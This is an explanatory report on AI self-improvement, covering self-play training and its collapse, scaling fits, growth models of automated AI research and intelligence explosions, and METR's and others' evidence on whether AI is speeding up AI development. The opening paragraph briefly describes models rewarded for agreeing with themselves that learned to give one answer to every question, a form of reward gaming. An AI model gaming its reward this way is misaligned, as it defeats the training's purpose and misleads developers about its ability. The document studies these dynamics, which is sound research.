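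Tasks such as writing essays or giving advice are harder still, because answers rarely match exactly, so a majority vote is of little use. Developers can ask a model to judge the answers, but *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) points out that the judge's competence then limits the quality of the reward. This survey cites a study in which collapse was the normal result when bad data got into training or the reward stopped reflecting reality. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which models rewarded for agreeing with themselves learned to give the same answer regardless of the question.

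### How long do the gains last?

Other systems also vary in how long they keep improving. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), scores levelled off after the third of six rounds. Search agents in *Dr. Zero* (2026) peaked within about 50 training steps, and more rounds added little or nothing. By contrast, a model that works with images and text in *MM-Zero* (2026) was still improving in its fifth round. Five rounds are too few to show that it would have continued, since R-Zero also showed no obvious problems through round three.

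Early gains can also understate later ones. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics competitions rose from 21.4 to 25.9 percent in the first ten steps. At that rate, the score would have reached about 35 percent by step 30, but it reached 66.4. It then slipped to 65.2 by step 50. The model's answers were more than four times longer at step 30 than at the start, so some of the gain probably came from longer reasoning.

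Starting with more data can help, but sometimes only slightly. *SWE-growth* (2026) trained a programming model by self-play until progress stopped, starting from 101, 400 or 1,000 source tasks. The final scores on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, were 32.0, 32.6 and 33.3 percent, so about ten times as many tasks raised the score by 1.3 points. On a test of work in a computer terminal, the largest set gave the worst result.

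### Are there scaling laws for self-improvement?

A few groups have fitted such laws, though usually to a single system. Bailey and colleagues used the sigmoid that Khatri and colleagues had fitted to ordinary RL, measuring compute by the number of attempts. The curve levels off at 67.1 percent of the target theorems solved for self-play with the Guide and 65.5 percent without it. If the fit is right, even 200 more rounds would leave about a third of the targets unsolved.

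The fit was stable, since removing the last 30 percent of the run lowered the estimated ceiling by only 1.6 percent. But this tests a forecast to only about 1.4 times the compute used for the fit, in one run of one model. The measure also makes a smooth curve more likely, because it counts every theorem the model has ever proved and so can't fall, even if the model forgets how to do some of the proofs. In this run, however, the share of targets the model could currently solve in eight attempts also rose steadily.

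Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, derived a curve from the generation–verification gap. They assume that the gap drives improvement and that improvement closes the gap, which gives

U(t) = U∞ + c·e^(−rt)

where U is the model's uncertainty about its answers, t is the number of passes through the data, U∞ is the final level, and c and r are fitted constants. Each pass removes the same fraction of what is left. If the first pass removes 40 percent of the removable uncertainty, the second removes 24 percent and the third 14 percent.

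The curve fitted several models and datasets well, and in principle a developer could use the early passes to estimate the limit. However, a model can have low uncertainty, meaning it is confident, and still be wrong. A model that gave the same answer to every question would have almost no uncertainty. The formula also has no term for a reversal, so it could not have predicted what happened to R-Zero.

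*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) reports the result closest to a pretraining scaling law. The experiment starts with two untrained networks and no human text. One network, the generator, writes small computer programs, and the other, the learner, predicts their output one byte at a time. The generator is rewarded for output that pushes the learner further in the direction it has recently been improving. Output that is random or already easy to predict earns little reward.

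The researchers then measured the learner's loss on real text, images, speech and music, none of which it had trained on. In each case the best loss fell with self-play compute as a power law with a floor, the same form that pretraining loss follows. The exponents were comparable to those for training directly on natural data. When the programs came from a fixed random source instead of the generator, loss fell much more slowly. The generator had learned to find useful patterns, such as the Fibonacci sequence, which appeared by round 512 but would have taken more than 53,000 rounds to appear at random.

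This result weakens one part of the argument that smoothness depends on pretraining. The training data changed with the model, yet loss still fell along a regular curve. But the system kept two other features of pretraining, a learning signal at every token and an average over many predictions. Running a program also gives an exact target for each prediction, which R-Zero lacks. The experiment used models with fewer than 25 million parameters, and the researchers chose the training settings using some natural text and DNA data. Self-play of this kind can't teach a model facts about the world, so the loss floor should be higher than for a model trained on human text. A developer would have to estimate that floor from self-play runs, because the pretraining curve doesn't show it.

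## What shape of progress do models of automated AI research predict?

Models of automated AI research allow progress to slow down, grow exponentially or keep speeding up. The outcome depends on whether better AI adds to research effort faster than further improvements become harder to find. Current estimates are too rough to show which outcome to expect, and all three would look similar at first.

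Self-play lets a model improve its own training data. With automated AI research, AI systems could also improve the code, the training methods and the design of the next model. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. In more recent models of automated research, mostly borrowed from economics, an explosion is only one possible result.

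### The growth equation

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress. Applied to AI, it is

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

where A is software efficiency, L is the amount of research, and the other letters are constants. When A doubles, developers can reach the same capability with half the computing power.

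λ is usually below 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.7 times as fast. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once software is four times as efficient, the same researchers improve it at only half the original percentage rate.

With a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth therefore keeps slowing. To hold it steady, research has to grow too, at a rate that satisfies

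growth rate of A = (λ/β) · growth rate of L

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew by a factor of two to three each year, and the supply of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3. Exponential growth in hiring and spending could therefore explain a smooth exponential trend in software efficiency.

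Now suppose that AI systems can do all the research and the stock of hardware stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ is smaller than β, growth slows as software improves. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is larger, growth accelerates and the curve becomes vertical at a finite date. Researchers who use the model expect some limit to slow the real process before then.

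### Why early data cannot settle the outcome

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last if λ − β is 0.2, and about 1.15 times as long if it is −0.2. The table shows how much software efficiency would increase if the first doubling took six months.

| Time since full automation | λ − β = −0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
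| 1 year | 3.7 times | 4 times | 4.5 times |
| 2 years | 10 times | 16 times | 38 times |
| 3 years | 24 times | 64 times | 1,800 times |

The curve in the last column becomes vertical after about 46 months, but after one year it is barely ahead of the others. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of recent software progress that range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, partly because they cover different model sizes and training stages, and nobody can currently measure progress precisely enough to tell 3.7 from 4.5.

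The curves would not be distinguishable any sooner on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. At that rate, the slowing and accelerating curves would be about 1.3 points apart after a year, well within the usual error range for a single model, and 28 points apart after three years.

The ambiguity lasts longer when λ and β are closer. If λ − β were 0.02, the curve would take 36 years to become vertical, and it would look exponential for much of that time. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* makes a similar point about the whole economy, where explosive growth could take decades to appear if the feedback were only just strong enough to cause it.

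### Estimates of the returns to research

Past human research gives some evidence about the ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research. This ratio is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If it is above 1, automated research would speed up. With λ = 1, the outer columns of the table correspond to returns of 0.83 and 1.25.

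*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) collected estimates from several fields. Epoch AI compared efficiency growth in image recognition with the number of people publishing on it, and estimated returns to research effort of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of RL and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

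Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures for AI research as a whole. They first raised the range to between 1 and 4 because the data left out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power, which the model holds fixed. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 percent, assuming that AI has fully automated the research, hardware stays constant and society doesn't intervene.

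The adjustments are the weakest part of this estimate. Each is a judgment that could change the returns by a factor of about two, enough to move most of the original figures from one side of 1 to the other. The estimates still show that an explosion is compatible with how software has improved so far.

### How strong is the feedback today?

AI systems still do only part of the research. For this situation, Cunningham and colleagues work out when feedback would be strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up without any growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

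returns to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of software progress > 1

They take the returns to research to be about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. One unit of software progress is a factor-of-e (about 2.7) increase in efficiency, which adds 6.5 ECI points. The condition therefore holds if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

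Their rough estimate of the actual productivity gain is at most 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

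Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. But they also think the benefit per point has been rising, so an average over 16 points may understate its current value. The threshold is just as uncertain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate they cite, the threshold falls to about 7 percent with their other figures unchanged, so 9 percent is enough. If research effort is growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold rises to about 23 percent.

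Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the nine authors, call the calculation a very loose first draft in a METR note, also titled *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They are most uncertain about how better models affect the speed of algorithmic progress, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Revenue could strengthen the feedback further, because more capable AI earns more money to spend on chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates full automation of software research with 5 percent automation in other sectors, and the growth curve becomes vertical within six years. Because the simulation assumes full automation of software research, it is not evidence that such automation is near.

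### Would a shortage of computing power stop an explosion?

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a huge AI workforce could end up waiting for chips. How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, represent research effort as

F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

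where K is research compute, L is labour, γ is the weight on compute and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a company gets 100 times as much labour but no more compute. Research effort increases about 30-fold if σ is 2, tenfold as σ approaches 1, and only twofold if σ is 0.5. In the last case, even unlimited labour could never do more than double it.

If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas would get easier to find.

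Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used more of it per employee. The size of this shift gave a σ of 2.58, which means that labour can replace compute easily. But frontier models also grew, so experiments near the frontier needed more and more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw compute, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

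The data are too limited to show which of these answers is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. If the true fraction was different but constant, the results would change little, but if it changed over time, both results could be distorted.

Eth and Davidson offer several reasons why fixed hardware might not stop progress. More efficient software reduces the compute that experiments need. AI researchers could plan experiments more carefully, stop them as soon as the result was clear, and work more on improvements that need little compute, such as better prompts. They could also run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's loss. Extrapolation depends on smooth scaling, so it should work better for pretraining than for RL, where small runs have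 predicted large ones less reliably. Smooth pretraining scaling could therefore help AI speed up research, which could make the trend over time less regular.

Another problem is that some algorithms may help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that pretraining methods have improved faster for frontier-sized models than for small ones. If software gains depend on growing compute, new algorithms would eventually stop improving results on fixed hardware. However, researchers may have found mostly large-scale improvements because their companies kept buying more chips. If the supply were fixed, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit it.

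### How long does one generation take?

The growth equation assumes that each improvement immediately helps produce the next one. In practice, a company has to find the improvement, train or update a model, and start using that model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, calls the time this cycle takes the generation time and shows that predicted progress depends heavily on it.

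Suppose software efficiency, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. If improvements feed back continuously, efficiency approaches infinity as the first year ends. If they feed back only once a year, efficiency goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. This is much faster than exponential growth, but efficiency stays finite because there are only finitely many yearly updates before any given date.

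A vertical curve therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough that their total stays finite. If generations last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. But if they last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total grows without limit, and the curve never becomes vertical, however much each generation adds.

Training runs for the largest models have taken months, which is an obstacle to rapid progress. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months.

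*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says it is very unlikely that anyone could keep shortening the whole cycle forever. If no generation could take less than a week, the runs in this example would reach that limit after about 18 months. Growth would then be exponential if each generation brought the same percentage gain. A gain of 10 percent a week would still make software about 140 times as efficient in a year.

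According to the essay, progress could plausibly begin as exponential growth at human speed, accelerate as generations became shorter, settle into exponential growth at machine speed, and then level off near some limit. Monthly growth that rose from 10 to 20 to 30 percent would fit the accelerating phase, but it would not mean that the curve was going to become vertical.

Whether the curve becomes vertical depends on every later generation, so even perfect measurements over a limited period could not show whether it will without an assumption about the form of the growth law. This is a stronger reason for caution about early data than measurement error. Strong returns to research today are still evidence for an explosion, but an explosion also depends on how far and how fast companies can cut the generation time.

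### The sceptics' case

In *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that AI is transforming AI research but expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. He thinks explosive progress requires that models can keep improving themselves, that each round brings a larger improvement than the last, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency along the way. He expects friction to undermine all three. He predicts that companies will get more repetition when they use more agents and compute on a problem, and that systems will become harder to improve as they grow more complex.

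The third requirement is stricter than the growth models imply, because friction, such as ideas getting harder to find, prevents an explosion only if it grows faster than the workforce. In an example from Eth and Davidson, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. The next doubling takes three papers, but the same hardware can now run two AI researchers, who finish in a month and a half. Ideas get 50 percent harder to find with each doubling, yet progress speeds up. If each doubling took three times as many papers as the last, the doublings would take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress would slow.

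Lambert's point about repetition can still be right, since it amounts to saying that λ is low. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly.

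Lambert also argues that AI can automate only a narrow part of research. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as the loss on a test set, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures. Cunningham and colleagues show how narrow automation could produce a temporary spurt of progress. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can fall by at most half. Progress stalls near that limit until AI can help with the other process.

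One reply is that researchers would move to the work AI couldn't do. Eth and Davidson calculate that if AI took over 95 percent of research tasks, the same researchers could put 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5 percent. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if AI learns new tasks fast enough. Lambert's main doubt is that AI will acquire research judgment, and neither reply shows that it will.

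In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback from AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that AI's impressive results run into sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown.

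Naam's gap is much larger than the one between 9 and 15 percent, though much of the difference could come from the productivity figure. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, that range would give 2 to 4 percent per ECI point, and the feedback would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger. The respondents were not all researchers at leading AI companies, and they estimated their own productivity, so the figure is no firmer than Anthropic's.

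Even if the gap is five to ten times today, the strength of the feedback can change as AI takes on more of the research, and Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The sceptics make a stronger case that automation alone doesn't guarantee an explosion than that the old pace will continue.

### How far could the old trend miss?

None of these models requires a sudden breakthrough. Even in an explosion, progress follows a continuous curve until it becomes vertical, so frequent enough measurements would show no jump. But the old trend reflects how fast companies added staff and chips, and that rate would no longer determine the pace of progress once AI did the research.

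Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months. They suggest, as an illustration, that the first doubling after full automation might take one month, because companies could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. If the returns to research were then 0.7, each doubling would take 35 percent longer than the one before. Progress would be slowing, but efficiency would still rise 32-fold in the first 300 days, compared with about threefold under the old trend.

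With returns of 3, each doubling would take only 63 percent as long as the last, and the curve would become vertical in less than three months unless progress reached a limit first. We can't infer the initial increase in speed or the distance to such a limit from the old trend. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden therefore treat both as separate assumptions alongside the returns to research.

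Even a constant increase in research speed would make a forecast based on past trends badly wrong. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of AI making research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the old rate. A capability index that had been rising in a straight line would still do so, but ten times as steeply.

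Automation will probably arrive in stages, which would make the change more gradual. A simple model by Thomas Kwa in METR's *Notes*, from February 2026, predicts 99 percent automation of AI research and development in about 2032. A gradual change would give forecasters more time to revise their estimates, but they would still have to work out whether the latest speedup was temporary.

The first equation also implies that progress would fall below the old trend if companies ran short of money or electricity before AI could replace the lost growth in staff and chips. AI's contribution might instead roughly cancel the shortfall. The capability trend would then stay straight even as AI took over more and more of the research, so a straight trend would not be evidence that the feedback was weak.

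## Has AI-assisted research already changed the pace of progress?

AI-assisted research has probably sped up progress at Anthropic, but the size of the change is very uncertain and outsiders can check only part of the evidence. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI had become the main reason. OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen much faster since early 2026, though AI-assisted research is only one of several possible explanations.

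### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR did not try the unreleased models, but it learned when most employees first got access to each one, so it could place them on the same timeline as public models.

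Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong thread with modified versions of METR's chart, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025.

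| METR's estimate | Pace since October 2025 relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95 percent interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The wider range comes mainly from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well.

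These assumptions matter because the best models now score close to 100 percent on many benchmarks. In the simple version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a slope of 0.2, a rise from 50 to 55 percent on a benchmark adds 1.0 index point, but a rise from 90 to 95 percent adds 3.7. If the last few tasks are easier or harder than the formula implies, recent gains will look too large or too small, while older gains from the middle of the scale will hardly change.

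METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the first explanation is right, part of the factor of 1.9 is an artefact of those low scores.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion is narrower. It applies only to tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, and METR is uncertain how these tasks relate to broader real-world ability.

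### Why does METR attribute most of the change to AI?

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute as an alternative explanation. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, it judged that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If progress was then exactly twice as fast as before, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and Anthropic would still be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution.

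The 80 percent is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Employees also voted with emoji in informal Slack polls, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

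A researcher who works faster does not necessarily speed up the company by the same amount. Suppose an experiment takes two days to program and eight days to run. If AI makes the programming 12 times faster, the experiment takes 8.2 days instead of 10, so each result arrives only 1.2 times as fast. A researcher can gain more by running several experiments at once, but only with enough chips.

According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described early signs that it might soon. So far, then, AI has mostly helped people do research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

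Readers can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful because they could show how much Anthropic's methods had improved, independently of its benchmark scores.

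### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic's own figures show that AI does much of the company's programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since counting lines measures quantity and not quality.

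Other measures come closer to research. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, and its success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose from 26 percent to 76 percent in the six months to May 2026. On a test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026.

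A large gain on one piece of code can be a small gain for a whole training run. Google DeepMind used its AlphaEvolve system to speed up one important operation in Gemini's training by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. The code in Anthropic's test probably had more room for improvement than code its engineers had already optimised for a large run.

Researchers disagree about how to convert such figures into productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Anthropic's earlier fourfold figure, taken literally, would mean that AI tools help the company as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast without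 AI, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood considers a speedup that large very unlikely.

The staff surveys are weak evidence either way. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and criticised its survey for a small sample, coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. Earlier METR research found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

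Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. This fits METR's finding that faster growth in compute did not cause the speedup at Anthropic. It also means that AI could have contributed a lot, since AI systems doing research would produce better algorithms. But algorithms were also improving quickly when people did nearly all the research, so Kaplan's statement alone does not show how much AI has added.

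### Why did OpenAI's loss start falling faster?

In November 2026, OpenAI published pretraining losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out code from the company's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to loss against release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

A bend in this chart doesn't mean that the scaling law for pretraining has failed. The law relates loss to compute, and the chart shows loss over time. If loss follows L = E + a·C^(−b), its rate of fall over time is

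−dL/dt = b · (L − E) · g

where E is the floor and g is the growth rate of the logarithm of compute. If g rises sevenfold, loss falls about seven times as fast, although every model is still on the same curve.

For illustration, if E = 0 and b = 0.050, the exponent Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, reducing loss from 0.90 to 0.76 would require about 29 times as much compute. A company that increased compute steadily over two years would see loss fall by about 0.07 each year. A second company that used the same pretrained model for 15 months and made the whole increase in the next nine would see loss stay flat and then fall at a rate of 0.19 a year. Both companies would end with the same model, and a forecaster who knew their compute could have predicted both paths.

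OpenAI may have followed something like the second path. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have used chips it had accumulated to train several larger models in quick succession. This explanation doesn't require any help from AI systems doing research. gw does not claim that it is certainly true, but considers it the one that other explanations have to beat.

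Better algorithms could also have made the line steeper, by lowering the loss reached with a given amount of compute. AI-assisted research would most likely have its effect here, but the algorithms could equally come from accumulated human work. A third possibility is a change in the training data. The test consists of OpenAI's code, so adding more or better code to the training mix could lower the measured loss without improving the model as much on other text. Raschka mentions adjusting the amount of code in the mix as an example of the fairly dull work that still produces gains in pretraining.

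Two further measurements would help to separate these explanations:

| Main cause | Loss plotted against training compute | Loss on other kinds of text |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | New models stay on the old curve | Also falls |
| Better algorithms | New models fall below the old curve | Also falls |
| More or better code in the data | New models fall below the old curve | Falls less, or not at all |

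OpenAI has not published the compute figures. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training operations on the horizontal axis.

The bend in loss also has no clear counterpart in OpenAI's capability scores. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes an explanation that METR researchers proposed on 5 December. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but models differ in how much they gain from writing many tokens before they answer. If OpenAI's earlier gains came mostly from longer reasoning and its later gains from better pretraining, the capability trend could stay straight while loss was flat and then fell quickly. METR presents this as a hypothesis and has reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual research.

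### Have discoveries outside the companies sped up?

If AI is speeding up research, the effect might also appear in public records of discoveries. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) examined such records for changes in slope around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR's staff checked it.

The clearest acceleration was in finding software vulnerabilities. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, reported 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. However, more serious categories of vulnerabilities generally grew more slowly. Across all software, the total number of vulnerabilities rose by 45 percent in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers exploited rose by only 10 percent.

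METR found that progress in mathematics had likely accelerated, though the acceleration was hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers per month almost doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. METR also counted three problems from well-known lists that AI had helped to solve in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, but considered this weak evidence. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which somewhat strengthens the case for acceleration.

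The records most similar to AI research showed no clear change. METR looked at seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, including the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed loss on fixed hardware. AI contributed five improvements to that record, but they made up a fairly small share of the progress. Stockfish, a chess program, kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year.

One of the seven, the best proven upper bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication, has since fallen sharply. The exponent describes how the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices. The bound fell by only 0.0024 between 2010 and 2024, to 2.3713, but by November 2026 an AI-generated proof from OpenAI had lowered it to 2.25. At the 2010–2024 rate, a reduction of that size would have taken about 700 years. This is a clear jump, but the result concerns extremely large matrices and does not by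 itself make AI training cheaper.

METR suggests several reasons why some fields sped up more than others. People may have spent much more money on AI to find vulnerabilities, some tasks may suit models better, and some records may be more reliable. AI companies also have a strong reason to keep better training algorithms secret. Anthropic limits how much its public model Claude Fable 5 will help develop frontier language models, so participants in public competitions may have weaker AI help than the company's own staff. The flat public records are therefore good evidence that AI had not sped up every kind of research by August, but only weak evidence about progress inside Anthropic.

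### Cotra's extrapolation

METR's finding has much larger implications if the acceleration causes further acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works through what a doubling of progress would require. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

She treats capability as the product of training compute and software efficiency. If compute grows at its old rate, software has to speed up by more than a factor of two to double the total. In general, if software used to supply a share w of the growth and total progress becomes s times as fast, software progress has to become

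1 + (s − 1)/w

times as fast. With s = 2, the result is 3 if w is one half and 2.5 if w is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's part in it.

Cotra also assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally to software research, so labour productivity has to rise by the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Finally, faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more effort. Cotra therefore estimates that labour productivity would have to rise roughly tenfold today, as if researchers had ten days to work for every day that passed.

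The agreement with the Slack polls' figure of 12 adds little support, because the polls are weak evidence and the calculation is very sensitive to its starting point. If software supplied half of earlier growth, METR's low figure of 1.3 would imply a labour speedup of 2.6 times before the adjustment for harder ideas, while its high figure of 3 would imply 25 times.

In Cotra's naive extrapolation, better models speed up researchers, who then build better models sooner, and this leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation. If that trend holds, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of the year.

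Cotra's point about harder ideas also explains how the acceleration could fade. In the growth equations used to model automated research, sustained progress requires research effort to keep growing, so a one-time increase in effort speeds progress up only temporarily. Suppose effort normally triples each year and AI causes a one-time tenfold increase in labour productivity. Under Cotra's assumption about labour and compute, that increase raises total effort 3.2-fold. If no work is duplicated (λ = 1), software progress would at first be 3.2 times as fast as before, then 1.7 times after six months and 1.3 times after a year. AI's contribution would have to keep growing to hold progress at twice the old rate. It may well do so, since the models are still improving, but one year of faster progress does not establish that it will.

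### Could something else explain the bend?

nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration is the same one that OpenAI went through when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, but a year later. On this reading, large-scale RL doubled each company's rate of progress once. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either change, so after its own change it caught up and took the lead. The best score across all companies could then speed up twice even though no single company did.

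In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, their combined revenue grew faster, even though each company's own growth rate stayed roughly the same.

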